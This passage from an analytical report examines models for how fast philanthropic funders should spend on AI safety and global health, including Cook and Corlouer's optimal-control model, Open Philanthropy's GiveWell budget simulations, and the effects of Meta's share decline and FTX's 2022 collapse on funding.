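Here g is the weight on research, and q sets how easily the two inputs can replace each other. If q is 1, they are perfect substitutes. If q is very negative, the scarcer input limits output.

The chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at time t is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(P − P₀)))

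P₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l is the steepness of the curve. The published appendix omits the reciprocal, so every "probability" would be greater than 1. It also has a sign error that would make influence grow instead of fade. The equation for I above corrects the sign.

Finally, the funder maximizes the chance of success over all possible arrival dates:

U = ∫ Q(t) × f(t) × e^(−dt) dt

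The function f(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t. The discount rate d covers other catastrophes and anything else that might make the work useless.

The solution uses optimal control, a method for choosing a whole path over time instead of a single number. It gives each stock a shadow price, the amount by which one more unit would raise the final objective. With prices v_M, v_R and v_I, the method combines today's contribution to success with the value of today's changes in the stocks:

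H = Q × f × e^(−dt) + v_M × dM/dt + v_R × dR/dt + v_I × dI/dt

On the best path, a small change in x or y leaves H unchanged. For research this means

v_M = v_R × a × x^(a − 1) × R^b

This means that the last dollar spent on research is worth as much as a dollar saved. Each price also has to change at a rate equal to minus the derivative of H with respect to the stock it prices (the appendix omits the minus sign). A dollar's price therefore falls at the rate of return, since a dollar today can become more dollars later. The price of research equals its expected help across all later dates when AGI might arrive, allowing for decay. At the end of the period, no money should remain, and more research or influence has no value.

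No formula gives the resulting schedule, so Cook and Corlouer solved the equations numerically. They warned that their program doesn't always find the best schedule.

The model's best research spending follows Trammell's rule, with n equal to 1 − a, if success rises linearly with research, research neither decays nor changes in price, and the chance of AGI is constant. Cook and Corlouer set a at 0.3, which makes n 0.7. With their 2 percent discount rate, an 8.5 percent return and AGI at a median of 18 years, the rule gives spending of 4.7 percent a year. Their own result for a 2040 median and medium difficulty is about 12 percent, so much of the difference appears to come from features the rule lacks, such as the S-shaped curve and the rising price of influence.

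### The inputs and Bankman-Fried's $17 billion

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook chose the default values. He wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more," and Corlouer did not necessarily endorse them. These are the main ones:

| Input | Default | Cook's 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $4 billion | $1–15 billion |
| Growth of money at first | 20% a year | 5–40% |
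| Growth of money later | 8.5% a year | 3–15% |
| Discount rate | 2% a year | 0.5–5% |
| Returns exponent for research | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 |
| Returns exponent for influence | 0.2 | 0.1–0.5 |

An exponent of 0.3 means that doubling research spending raises the yearly growth of research by 23 percent. Doubling spending on influence raises its yearly growth by only 15 percent. Cook also assumed that research loses about 3 percent of its value a year, while influence loses half its value in 2.8 years. In the model, a dollar bought 60 percent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy only 2 percent as much.

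The $4 billion estimate relied heavily on FTX. Cook used $8.2 billion for Moskovitz, $17 billion for Bankman-Fried and $7.1 billion for everyone else, and assumed that roughly 15 percent of the $32.3 billion total was for AI risk. That gives $4.8 billion, which he rounded down to "at least" $4 billion. The 15 percent is uncertain too, since the appendix gives Open Philanthropy's past AI spending as $157 million (10 percent of its grants) in one place and $243.5 million (16 percent) in another.

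Bankman-Fried's fortune was more than half of the total. Without it, the starting money falls in proportion from $4 billion to $1.9 billion. Cook and Corlouer had already calculated that halving the starting money lowers the model's measure of success by nearly a third, from 0.317 to 0.219. A 50 percent increase in money would raise it only to 0.386. The measure is lower than the probability of success because it discounts later successes by 2 percent a year, so a success in 2040 counts for about 70 percent as much as one in 2022.

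The estimated growth rate also depended on Bankman-Fried's fortune. Cook compared $10 billion in 2015 with $32.3 billion in mid-2022 and got 21 percent a year, though over seven years it is closer to 18 percent. Without Bankman-Fried's money, the total grew to $15.3 billion, or about 6 percent a year. In the model, having less money and expecting slower growth each lower the best spending rate. A funder with little money should save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the success curve, while a rich one can start spending toward it immediately.

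### Nine answers from 5 to 35 percent

Cook and Corlouer reported nine cases, combining three median dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty. The probability that AGI arriving in 2022 would have gone well was 25 percent in the easy case, 10 percent in the medium case and 4 percent in the hard case. The success curve also became less steep as difficulty increased. The table gives the approximate best spending rate for 2022–2030. The figure in brackets is the percentage by which the best schedule beats spending a constant 4 percent a year, split equally between research and influence.

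| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (gain 37.6%) | 18% (gain 18.4%) | 15% (gain 11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (gain 39.3%) | 12% (gain 14.9%) | 10% (gain 12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (gain 12.3%) | 8% (gain 5.85%) | 5% (gain 1.55%) |

The paper's text is not always consistent about these rates. For the hard case with a 2050 median, it gives about 5 percent in one place, 6.5 percent in another and apparently 9 percent in a third. It also puts the gain in the middle case at around 30 percent, twice the figure in the paper's table.

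The gains are smaller than one might expect from the differences in spending. In the middle case, a funder would triple its spending rate, from 4 to 12 percent, for a 14.9 percent improvement. If the best schedule gives a success measure of 0.317, the constant 4 percent gives about 0.276. Losing half the money lowers the success measure more than twice as much as this error in timing. In the hard case with a late median, the choice barely affects the result. Economists would call this a *flat optimum*, meaning that a wide range of other values do almost as well as the best one. With a 2030 median and easy or medium difficulty, though, spending too slowly greatly lowers the success measure.

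The spending rates also affect capital differently from how a real funder might expect, because money in the model grows so fast. Growth starts at 20 percent a year and declines smoothly toward 8.5 percent, averaging about 14 percent over 2022–2030, so a funder that spends 12 percent a year would still get richer. If its money earned only 5 percent, the same spending rate would shrink its capital by more than 40 percent in eight years. Cook and Corlouer's default is to spend exactly what the money earns, so spending under it also starts at about 20 percent a year. The best schedule is generally only 5 to 15 percent better than this default.

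When they changed one input at a time, a higher discount rate raised early spending, as in the simple rule. More slowly diminishing returns also raised it, though in the simple rule this happens only if the discount rate is higher than the return on investments. Saving for late AGI despite expecting it early was rarely the best plan. Their example of a case where it was best needs a 0.5 percent discount rate, a chance of success close to zero if AGI came at once, and research that can easily replace influence. They were puzzled that spending should be faster both when research is easy to do in parallel and when it has to proceed one step at a time.

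They also added a "fire alarm," a warning that AGI is a known, short time away. An alarm that let funders spend 10 percent of their money over six months raised the success measure by 36 percent. This result is unreliable because it depends on the units used for money. Research spending has an exponent of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. If $400 million a year is entered as 400, in millions, it buys less than a quarter as much research after the alarm as before. If it is entered as 0.4, in billions, it buys a quarter more. The nine main cases have no alarm, so this problem doesn't affect them.

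Cook and Corlouer wrote that a second model also supported faster spending. In it, the funder builds up capacity, such as skills, trust and money, and later uses it up on work with short-lived benefits. If the median AGI forecast is 2030, the funder should use up 5 to 10 percent of its capacity a year, compared with at most about 3 percent if the median is 2040 or 2050. These percentages aren't directly comparable with shares of money spent, but they give little support to spending 10 or 18 percent a year when AGI is further away.

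### What uncertainty does to the answer

A funder that knows which of the nine cases it is in can use them to decide what to do. On November 29, 2022, after FTX had collapsed, Cook added a *Monte Carlo model*, a simulation run many times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges. This version also allowed negative returns. He looked for simple rules that did best on average across all the draws.

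The best fixed spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8 percent a year until then and 6 percent afterward. Cook warned that he had used few samples. His calculation allowed for a fire alarm. He thought the best rates would probably be higher without one, although adding an alarm to the main model had raised early spending.

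A range of 4 to 6 percent is a much weaker argument for change than one of 5 to 35 percent, and it includes the constant 4 percent rate that served as the poor baseline in the nine cases. Cook and Corlouer still concluded that AI risk funders were spending too slowly, because they had estimated those funders' rate at no more than 3 percent.

That comparison depends on the value used for Moskovitz's fortune. They calculated Open Philanthropy's current spending rate from the 2021 value but set the model's starting money from the much lower 2022 value. Using the 2022 value for both would put the current rate at 5.9 percent. For the field as a whole, the $111 million that Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund gave is 2.8 percent of the model's $4 billion. Without Bankman-Fried's money, Open Philanthropy's $80 million is 4.2 percent of the remaining $1.9 billion. By the time Cook published the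 simulation, its result was therefore weak evidence that the surviving funders were spending too slowly.

### Why the two models disagree

If AGI is expected in about a decade, Dickens calculates an optimal spending rate of 5 percent a year, while Cook and Corlouer calculate 25 to 35 percent. Much of this difference comes from how they value money left over when AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer count only success, so they treat leftover money as wasted, while Dickens counts only the money left after a safe transition.

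In an earlier draft of Dickens's model, leftover money had no value. The best plan was then to spend a much larger share each decade, and under some conditions to spend everything at a certain point. Dickens changed that assumption because a funder that can buy only safety research will obviously buy a lot of it.

But the new payoff makes survival worth surprisingly little. Suppose the funder would have $1 billion left after AGI, and could spend half of it now to make survival more likely. If capital is counted in millions of dollars, the logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9 and the logarithm of 500 is 6.2, so the spending is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of survival by at least 11 percent, for example from 50 to 55.6 percent. Most people who worry about extinction would pay $500 million for a far smaller improvement. If capital is counted in single dollars, the required increase falls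 to about 3.5 percent, so the best spending rate depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units.

So 5 percent is not a convincing ceiling for a funder who cares about everyone's survival and not just about its own later giving. But Cook and Corlouer assume that the funder has already decided how much money to set aside for AI safety, and they acknowledge that their model can't compare AI safety with other uses of the money. Moskovitz and Tuna also fund global health and animal welfare, so each dollar they move to AI safety is one less for those causes. The model could help them decide how fast to spend a fixed AI budget, but not how large that budget should be.

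Dickens's model also leaves out influence. It includes only research, which never decays or gets more expensive. Cook and Corlouer's funder also has to replace influence as it fades and buy more before its price rises.

The authors disagreed less about what funders should do in practice. In a reply to a comment, Dickens guessed that longtermist donors were more likely than not spending below the best rate. He also expected their spending to rise a lot as more people became able to use the money.

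### Outside research, new donors and staff

Cook and Corlouer's model counts only research that the funder pays for, which they considered its biggest weakness, especially for people who expect AGI late. Universities and AI companies also work on safety, and some of what they produce would make the funder's own research unnecessary. Cook and Corlouer suggested raising the discount rate to allow for this, which would favor spending early. But outside research could also make the funder's projects cheaper or more useful later, which would favor waiting, and a higher discount rate cannot represent both effects.

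A more basic problem is that the model treats money from new donors as a return on saving. Much of the 20 percent growth rate came from the arrival of Bankman-Fried's fortune, which had nothing to do with how much Moskovitz saved. The model applies that growth to every dollar kept in the fund, so it exaggerates the reward for waiting. If a funder expects new donors regardless of what it does, it should count some of their money in its budget and spend more of its own now.

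For example, with n at 1 and a discount rate of 7.4 percent, a funder with $4 billion that followed Trammell's rule would spend about $300 million a year. If it also expected new donors to bring money worth $2 billion today, it would spend 7.4 percent of $6 billion, or about $450 million, which is 11 percent of its own capital. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that he preferred to count mainly money that donors already had, because savings are most valuable if new donors never come. Cook and Corlouer tried adding a predictable flow of new donors and doubted that it would change their recommendations much. But a predictable flow doesn't account for the chance that one very rich donor appears or disappears.

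*Grantmaking capacity*, the amount a funder's staff can find, assess and approve in a year at acceptable quality, limits what the funder can do next year. None of these models includes it. On $4 billion, a 12 percent rate means spending $480 million a year, more than four times what Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund were giving to AI. A 35 percent rate means $1.4 billion, over twelve times what they were giving. With an exponent of 0.3, quadrupling research spending produces about 50 percent more research right away. A funder that runs out of good applications, or of people to judge them, might get much less than that in the first year.

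Trammell believed in 2020 that Open Philanthropy was saving because it had not yet hired enough people to spend faster. Sempere and Trammell built a model that includes labor as well as money, in which a movement can pay to recruit members or to do direct work. Under their assumptions, a patient movement's membership eventually levels off while its spending keeps growing. They left out risks that the movement could reduce, such as extinction, so the model does not give a spending rate for AI safety.

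When a commenter asked about people instead of money, Dickens reran his model. He assumed that recruiting and training returned 20 percent a year, that the field had 1 percent of the labor it would need, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. The best plan in the model was for everyone to build capacity until 2050 and then start safety research, using about 30 percent of the available labor each decade. If AGI arrived before then, the field would have done no safety research.

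Cook and Corlouer suggested a more practical change, letting the return on this year's spending depend on how much the funder spent last year. A funder would then have a reason to expand gradually and to start hiring before it wanted to spend more. They left this out because it would make the model harder to use and perhaps impossible to solve.

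## Using a model to set a budget: Open Philanthropy's global health giving

Unlike Dickens, Cook and Corlouer, who built their models from outside the large funders, Open Philanthropy built its own and used it to choose a yearly budget for global health, not AI safety. This is the clearest public case of a large funder using a timing model. From 2020 to 2022, Open Philanthropy used the model to help decide how much of Moskovitz and Tuna's money to give to the charities that GiveWell recommends, which mostly fight malaria and other health problems in poor countries. Giving to these charities is much easier to model than AI safety spending because GiveWell publishes estimates of what a dollar achieves at each of them.

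### A yearly budget and a benchmark grant

In 2015, GiveWell's charities could have used $100 million or more, so Good Ventures' 5 percent cap and cash-transfer benchmark did not determine how much it should give them.

According to GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), the charities had $24.9 million in funding needs that Good Ventures should meet in full. They had about $89 million in needs that were better uses of money than cash transfers and would suit small donors. GiveWell recommended giving the larger of the first sum and half of the second, which came to $44.4 million. It chose half so that other people would still have a reason to give. If Good Ventures waited each year and then filled whatever gap remained, a small donor's gift would only save Good Ventures money.

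A year later, in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) kept the 5 percent cap but replaced cash transfers as the benchmark with the good that the last dollar of the fortune would do, perhaps decades later. He imagined four ways Open Philanthropy might find much better uses for billions of dollars, such as a large and urgent need for money in AI safety or biosecurity. He assumed that each had an independent 10 percent chance of making the last dollar five times as good as a dollar given to GiveWell's charities today. The chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent, so the last dollar is worth at least 0.34 × 5, or 1.7 times as much as a dollar given now, even if it is worth nothing otherwise.

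Taken alone, this was an argument for giving GiveWell's charities as little as possible. Karnofsky recommended $50 million, close to the previous year's amount. He didn't trust an estimate that could easily reverse, and swings of $100 million a year would have made planning very hard for charities. He also wanted some of the money to go to conventional charity in case the reasoning behind the more unusual causes was badly wrong. He wrote that Open Philanthropy applied its framework "very loosely and informally."

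### Separate buckets of capital

In early 2018 Open Philanthropy gave up on a single benchmark. Comparing bed nets with better conditions for chickens or a lower risk of extinction depends on moral questions that its staff could not settle, and under any common measure nearly all the money would probably have gone to one kind of cause. It planned instead to divide its capital into buckets, each with its own standard. Longtermist buckets would probably get at least half, and about 10 percent would go to "straightforward charity," which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations.

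Under this plan, a longtermist grant has to do more good than the last longtermist dollar the funder would otherwise spend. Applying this standard requires an estimate of what that last dollar will achieve. Open Philanthropy's 2020 simulation provided such an estimate only for straightforward charity, and there was no comparable public model for the bucket that funded AI safety.

The new method still required much judgment in setting the 2017 budget. Open Philanthropy split the 10 percent into two halves: 5 percent of each year's total grants would go to straightforward charity, and 5 percent of all capital would be set aside for GiveWell to spend quickly or slowly. Open Philanthropy offered GiveWell a range of budgets that would spend this capital over anywhere from 5 years to 50 years or more. With a 5 percent return, the annuity formula gives annual spending of 23 percent of the starting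 sum over 5 years and 5.5 percent over 50 years, a fourfold difference.

GiveWell chose an amount near the fast end. Open Philanthropy added the two parts, subtracted what it had already promised to GiveWell's other work, checked that the change from the previous year wasn't too large, and rounded to $75 million. Open Philanthropy (2019) used the same starting assumptions to reach $54.6 million two years later.

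### The 2020 simulation

In 2020 Open Philanthropy kept the 10 percent assumption but worked out the timing with a Monte Carlo model, which it built with a lot of help from GiveWell. Karnofsky (2020), in *2020 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, named four of its inputs:

- how quickly opportunities get worse as more money goes out in the same year, which favors spreading the money over time
- how quickly good opportunities disappear as the world gets richer and healthier, which favors spending early
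- how fast other donors increase their giving, which also favors spending early, before they have filled the best gaps
- the expected return on investments, which favors waiting

In the model, a range of spending levels was "nearly equally optimal." Moskovitz and Tuna preferred to spend faster, all else equal, so Open Philanthropy chose $100 million, a round number at the top of the range. This was almost twice the 2019 amount. Karnofsky did not publish the bottom of the range, so readers can't tell how much of the increase came from the model and how much from the donors' preference.

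GiveWell expected to find better opportunities in the next few years, so it wanted funding to grow gradually instead of jumping to a higher level and staying there. Open Philanthropy built this into the analysis, which affected the result. According to GiveWell (2021), Open Philanthropy also checked the $100 million budget against a list of actual needs, to make sure that highly cost-effective programs could use all of it and that it covered the needs that couldn't wait.

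GiveWell recommended $70 million in grants in November and held back $30 million until January, when it expected to know more. It set aside $9.2 million of the $70 million for the best opportunities in 2023. A yearly budget in this model is therefore the amount the funder hands over, which the charities may spend up to three years later.

### The 9 percent rule

By November 2021, Open Philanthropy had concluded from the simulation that, as a general rule, it should spend around 9 percent of the relevant assets a year on charities like those GiveWell recommends, given a deadline about 50 years away. Level payments over 50 years at a 5 percent return would be only 5.5 percent of the starting capital a year. The recommended pace was faster largely because child mortality and extreme poverty are falling, which will leave fewer cheap ways to save lives later. The model also implied that yearly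 giving should rise quickly to a peak and then shrink in dollar terms every year. Open Philanthropy suspected this might be a flaw in the model.

Trammell's simple rule gives a similar pattern, although it has no deadline and so only approximates the simulation. Open Philanthropy set n, the rate at which returns diminish, at 0.375 for GiveWell's charities. Doubling their funding then lowers the value of the last dollar by only 23 percent. With a 5 percent return, a spending rate of 9 percent corresponds to a discount rate of 6.5 percent:

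s = r − (r − d)/n = 0.05 − (0.05 − 0.065)/0.375 = 0.09

Spending then falls by 4 percent a year. But if d, the rate at which opportunities fade, is 5.5 percent, the best spending rate drops to 6.3 percent, and if d is 7.5 percent, it rises to 11.7 percent. An error of one percentage point in d changes the best spending rate by almost three points, and nobody knows d to within a point.

The faster pace meant accepting less cost-effective grants, so Open Philanthropy lowered its funding bar for GiveWell's charities by about 20 percent. It then tripled its support. *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Berger, 2021) announced $300 million for that year and a tentative $500 million a year for 2022 and 2023. Besides the modeling, Berger gave three reasons: GiveWell had found many more good programs, Open Philanthropy expected to have more money, and it now valued saving lives more highly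 relative to raising incomes. Fixed plans also made it easier to hand over part of the work to GiveWell.

GiveWell planned to carry about $110 million of its 2021 funds into 2022 because it expected to find much better uses for them over the next few years. So although Open Philanthropy increased its giving partly because modeling results supported faster spending, GiveWell held some of the extra money instead of spending it right away.

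### The July 2022 revision

In July 2022, after a 40 percent fall in assets, Open Philanthropy replaced the tentative $500 million with a firm $350 million. In *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, Berger and Favaloro (2022) now put the best pace at 8 to 10 percent a year of the money that Open Philanthropy planned to spend eventually on programs like GiveWell's. To follow that pace, Open Philanthropy sets its bar for funding so that the grants above it in the coming year add up to that percentage.

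Under the model, the bar was roughly 1,100x to 1,200x, up from about 1,000x. A bar of 1,000x means that each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The new bar was consistent with a gift of $250 million to $450 million, depending on which programs GiveWell found and how much other donors gave. Waiting to learn both would have brought back the problem of 2015, when GiveWell worried about discouraging other donors, so Open Philanthropy committed to the middle of the range.

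Giving the same percentage of the smaller fortune would have cut the $500 million to $300 million. Open Philanthropy expected to cut GiveWell's share even more, because many of GiveWell's programs are so close to the bar that a small rise rules them out. But the figure went back up because GiveWell was on track to find at least $600 million in programs eight or more times as good as cash transfers, rather than the $430 million Open Philanthropy had expected.

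In a footnote to the same announcement, Open Philanthropy (2022) reported that Berger believed talk of the tentative $500 million plan, together with GiveWell's plan to carry money forward, had already led some donors to hold back. He felt partly responsible for the funding gap that GiveWell now faced.

The 8 to 10 percent rule is hard to check against the budget because Berger and Favaloro did not say how large the relevant assets were. A gift of $350 million is 8 to 10 percent of $3.5–4.4 billion. Cook and Corlouer assumed that Open Philanthropy had $17.8 billion in 2021. If so, it had about $10.7 billion after its assets fell, and the relevant assets would have been 33 to 41 percent of that total. But in November 2021 Open Philanthropy had expected GiveWell's recommendations to get only modestly more than 10 percent. It may have raised that share, counted other money as relevant, or given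 more than its rule implied.

The simulation also assumed that the returns curve has the same shape however fast spending grows. Berger and Favaloro knew this was unrealistic, because quadrupling a budget within a year would probably mean accepting much worse grants than quadrupling it over a decade. They adjusted separately for some of these limits on rapid growth.

The table lists the amounts that Open Philanthropy and its predecessor set for GiveWell's recommendations. In some years, the amounts include smaller programs as well as top charities.

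| Year | Amount | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $44.4 million | Half of the suitable funding gaps |
| 2016 | $50 million | Judgment, staying near the previous year |
| 2017 | $75 million | 10 percent bucket, with a pace GiveWell chose |
| 2019 | $54.6 million | 10 percent bucket |
| 2020 | $100 million | Top of the simulation's range |
| 2021 | $300 million | Simulation, more assets and better opportunities |
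| 2022 | $350 million | Middle of the simulation's range |

### Why a $100 million error costs only $5 million

The $250–450 million range reflects uncertainty about GiveWell's opportunities and other donors. Even without that uncertainty, many budgets would have been nearly as good as the best one because of the shape of the returns curve. Open Philanthropy estimated that giving $100 million too much or too little would do about as much harm as wasting $5 million.

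At the best budget, the last dollar given to GiveWell's charities does as much good as the last dollar spent on anything else, now or later. Giving these charities one dollar too many or too few therefore barely reduces the total good done. Each further dollar of error reduces it slightly more than the one before, because the value of another dollar to these charities moves further from the value of a dollar spent elsewhere.

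On a graph of value per dollar against spending, the loss is the area between the returns curve and the bar. For small errors this is roughly a triangle. Its base is the misplaced amount, Δ. Its height is g, the gap between the value of the last misplaced dollar and the bar, as a share of the bar:

loss = ½ × Δ × g

$5 million = ½ × $100 million × g

g = 0.10

So after an extra $100 million, the last dollar does about 10 percent less good than a dollar at the bar. The published value of n gives nearly the same answer. If the best gift is $350 million and the returns curve applies to Open Philanthropy's giving alone, the last dollar of a $450 million gift does (450/350)^(−0.375), or 91 percent, as much good as a dollar at the bar.

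A larger error makes the triangle both wider and taller, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. Under the same assumptions, and if a dollar kept back is always worth the bar, the exact areas are as follows:

| Gift | Loss, in dollars wasted |
|---|---|
| $0 | $210 million |
| $100 million | $54 million |
| $250 million | $6 million |
| $350 million | $0 |
| $450 million | $5 million |
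| $500 million | $10 million |
| $700 million | $46 million |
| $1.05 billion | $147 million |

A model like this can rule out extremes, such as giving nothing or three times the best amount, but it leaves the final figure to preference. It gives only a weak reason to prefer $350 million to $450 million, or even to the original $500 million. The donors' wish to spend faster could therefore settle the 2020 budget with little loss of impact, and so could the wish for a firm early commitment in 2022. Even so, the $100 million difference between the middle and the top of the 2022 range was more than the $80 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI risk in 2021.

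A loss that is small for the funder can also mean many deaths. In 2023, Open Philanthropy cited GiveWell's estimate that its top charities prevent a death for around $5,000. At that rate, wasting $5 million means about 1,000 more deaths, and moving $100 million affects when or how the funder prevents about 20,000 deaths.

The $5 million figure also assumes that the model is right about everything except the size of the gift. If money kept for later does only half as much good as the model predicts, holding back $100 million that could have gone to grants at the bar loses about $50 million worth of good, ten times the $5 million figure. In 2021, Open Philanthropy wasn't confident that its bar was within a factor of 2 of the correct value. With n at 0.375, halving the bar multiplies the best gift by more than six. Some errors would affect the bar and the estimates for GiveWell's charities equally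 and cancel out, but an error about the value of future grants would not.

Missing the best budget probably wastes more money in AI safety. Research and advocacy depend on scarce people, and Open Philanthropy's starting assumption was that returns to research and advocacy are closer to logarithmic (n of about 1). With that value, missing a best budget of $350 million by $100 million wastes $12 million if the funder gives too much and $18 million if it gives too little, which is still only 3 to 5 percent of the budget.

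### The unpublished model

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the full simulation. In December 2020 Karnofsky wrote that the staff were still writing it up and checking it, and hoped to share the details. In November 2021 the organization was "still hoping to share that analysis and code." In July 2022 Berger and Favaloro hoped to publish it within a year, once they had more confidence in it.

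The later announcements don't give the simulation's equations or the ranges of its inputs either. The October 2023 announcement and Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) set new budgets and bars without them. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) refers to "our modeling" only in general terms and again cites Good Ventures' preference for spending faster.

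Open Philanthropy published the rule behind the triangle and the value of n, so outsiders can check it. The 8 to 10 percent rule and the $250–450 million range both depend on input ranges that only the funder has seen, so they can't be checked in the same way.

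## Resetting the budget after the losses of 2022

Open Philanthropy had published no comparable model for its longtermist grants when it had to reset the budget for them in late 2022. Moskovitz's fortune had shrunk with Meta's share price, and then Bankman-Fried's disappeared. The staff set a new funding bar in under two months, mostly by ranking past grants and using their judgment.

### Two fortunes shrink

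Meta's shares fell 22 percent in after-hours trading on February 2, 2022, after heavy spending on virtual reality cut its profit, as Ortutay (2022) reported in *Shares of Facebook parent Meta plunge 22% on lower profits*. By July, Open Philanthropy's available assets had fallen about 40 percent since the end of 2021, according to Berger and Favaloro. In late October, Meta's shares lost almost 25 percent in a day, leaving them down about 70 percent for the year, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Facebook parent Meta is having a no-good, horrible day* (2022). Diversifying into other technology companies would have helped only partly, because the technology-heavy Nasdaq index was down 31 percent over twelve months, according to CBS News' *Meta's value has plunged by $700 billion*.

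Open Philanthropy's assets fell by roughly half over 2022, according to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024). Much of the loss came from Meta, though Moskovitz had been gradually moving money out of the company. Outsiders could not easily tell how much was left. Karnofsky wrote in November that public estimates of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's wealth were substantially too low, partly because they left out money already in foundations. Moskovitz replied that Bloomberg's estimate looked close, apart from omitting about $3 billion in foundations, but that Forbes's was only about half of Bloomberg's, according to *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*. Cook and Corlouer had used Forbes's figure, so their model probably started with too little of Moskovitz's money, and the 5.9 percent AI spending rate that follows from the same figure is probably too high.

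Open Philanthropy still recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, up from roughly $400 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. It had planned to double its giving but changed course midway through the year. Its assets halved while its grants grew by more than 60 percent, so grants as a share of year-end assets roughly tripled. Most of that increase came from falling markets rather than a decision to spend faster.

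The second loss, from FTX's collapse, took about a week. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022 (Morris, 2022, *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO*). The Future Fund's team, including Beckstead and MacAskill, resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honor many of its grants. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers, and a jury convicted him in 2023.

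Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it had planned around the Future Fund. Berger said it had predicted, "very wrongly, in hindsight," that the fund would eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. Without that money, its forecast of future funding for global catastrophic risks (its name for the longtermist portfolio since 2023) fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy assumes logarithmic returns where it lacks good data, so halving the total funding doubles the value of the last dollar. The collapse therefore made each of its remaining longtermist dollars more valuable, and its own assets had also fallen. Both changes justified a higher bar for grants, and Berger thought both strengthened the case for shifting money toward AI safety and biosecurity. The fall in assets did so because a higher bar rules out more global health grants, which cluster close to it, than longtermist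 grants, which vary more in value.

### What grantees lost

Some grantees never received money the Future Fund had promised them. Korbinian Kettnaker began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, expecting a $158,000 grant to cover fees and living costs. The money had not arrived when FTX failed. Kettnaker's college set a deadline of January 31 to find another funder, and Kettnaker left the next day, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). Reuters used the fund's deleted website to count at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and over $13 million for university research in all.

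Grantees who had already been paid could not safely spend the money, even though they might never have to return it. Under US bankruptcy law, a court can order the return of payments made in the 90 days before a filing, and FTX had two years to bring such claims. In February 2023 the company asked recipients to return its payments by the end of the month and said it might sue those who refused. A lawyer told Reuters that about a dozen people with grants of $100,000 to $2 million had made contact. None of those the lawyer had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait.

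The larger organizations were exposed too. The Future Fund had awarded $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview, according to Fortune (2022). Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre, later paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, equal to the total it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

Small donors to AI safety also became poorer, because many held cryptocurrency or technology shares. By August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was confident it could give $1 million a month to projects above its funding bar, but it expected only about $120,000 a month from the public. Open Philanthropy agreed to add $2 for every $1 donated, up to $3.5 million over six months. That would bring the monthly total to $360,000 and leave $640,000 of good projects unfunded each month. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund for movement building,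 expected to fall short by another $600,000 a month.

Open Philanthropy could have closed the first of these gaps for less than $8 million a year. It chose a match instead of a fixed grant because it wanted the two funds to depend less on its opinion of them. Their chairs, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, were to step down for the same reason. The Long-Term Future Fund had used up its whole match by December 21, so the public must have given it at least $1.75 million in under five months, about three times what the fund had forecast. By then the Infrastructure Fund had used only $1.3 million of its match.

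### The pause

As FTX was failing in November, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy was pausing most new longtermist commitments. The pause covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community, and he expected it to last about a month. He gave three reasons for a higher funding bar: the Future Fund's grantees would now need other funders, Open Philanthropy had less money, and the longtermist community and the cost of supporting it were both growing. He still expected to spend billions of dollars on these causes over the coming decades.

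The staff still honored existing commitments and gave core grantees what they needed to avoid serious disruption. They could also approve a new grant if it was urgent and very likely to meet the new bar, especially if it was small. Calls for applications stayed open, but the staff mostly stopped evaluating applications.

Open Philanthropy also invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked in its longtermist areas. Grantees could apply if the fund had not paid them, or if they wanted to set aside the money it had paid them for FTX's creditors and depositors. Open Philanthropy kept the form short and asked applicants to attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund rather than write something new. It promised to judge applications by its usual standard, with some allowance for stability, and warned that it might reject a sizable share. One commenter proposed that it insure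 grantees against having to repay FTX, which might cost little and would save them a lot of worry. Another pointed out that people are more likely to sue someone who has insurance. Open Philanthropy declined to offer the insurance.

Several commenters thought Open Philanthropy should spend more in the next year, not less. They argued that money had suddenly become scarce while the supply of talented people and ideas had not changed, so each dollar should now do an unusual amount of good. They also argued that if Open Philanthropy expected new donors to bring its funding bar down again later, it should lower the bar now. The timing models use the same reasoning. Under their best plan, moving a dollar from one year to another can't do more good. Others replied that the Future Fund's support didn't prove a project was worth saving, and that three months of money to help people move on might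 be better than funding weak projects for a year.

### Ranking 18 months of grants

The pause ended around the end of December, and Karnofsky explained the new bar on January 30, 2023. Each team lead had ranked the grants their team had made over the previous 18 months. Karnofsky merged these lists into one, mostly deferring to the leads, and added some grants by funders associated with FTX. The rankings were based on rough estimates of impact and the grantmakers' intuitions. A large grant could appear more than once, because the first $1 million for a project might rank well above the next $1 million.

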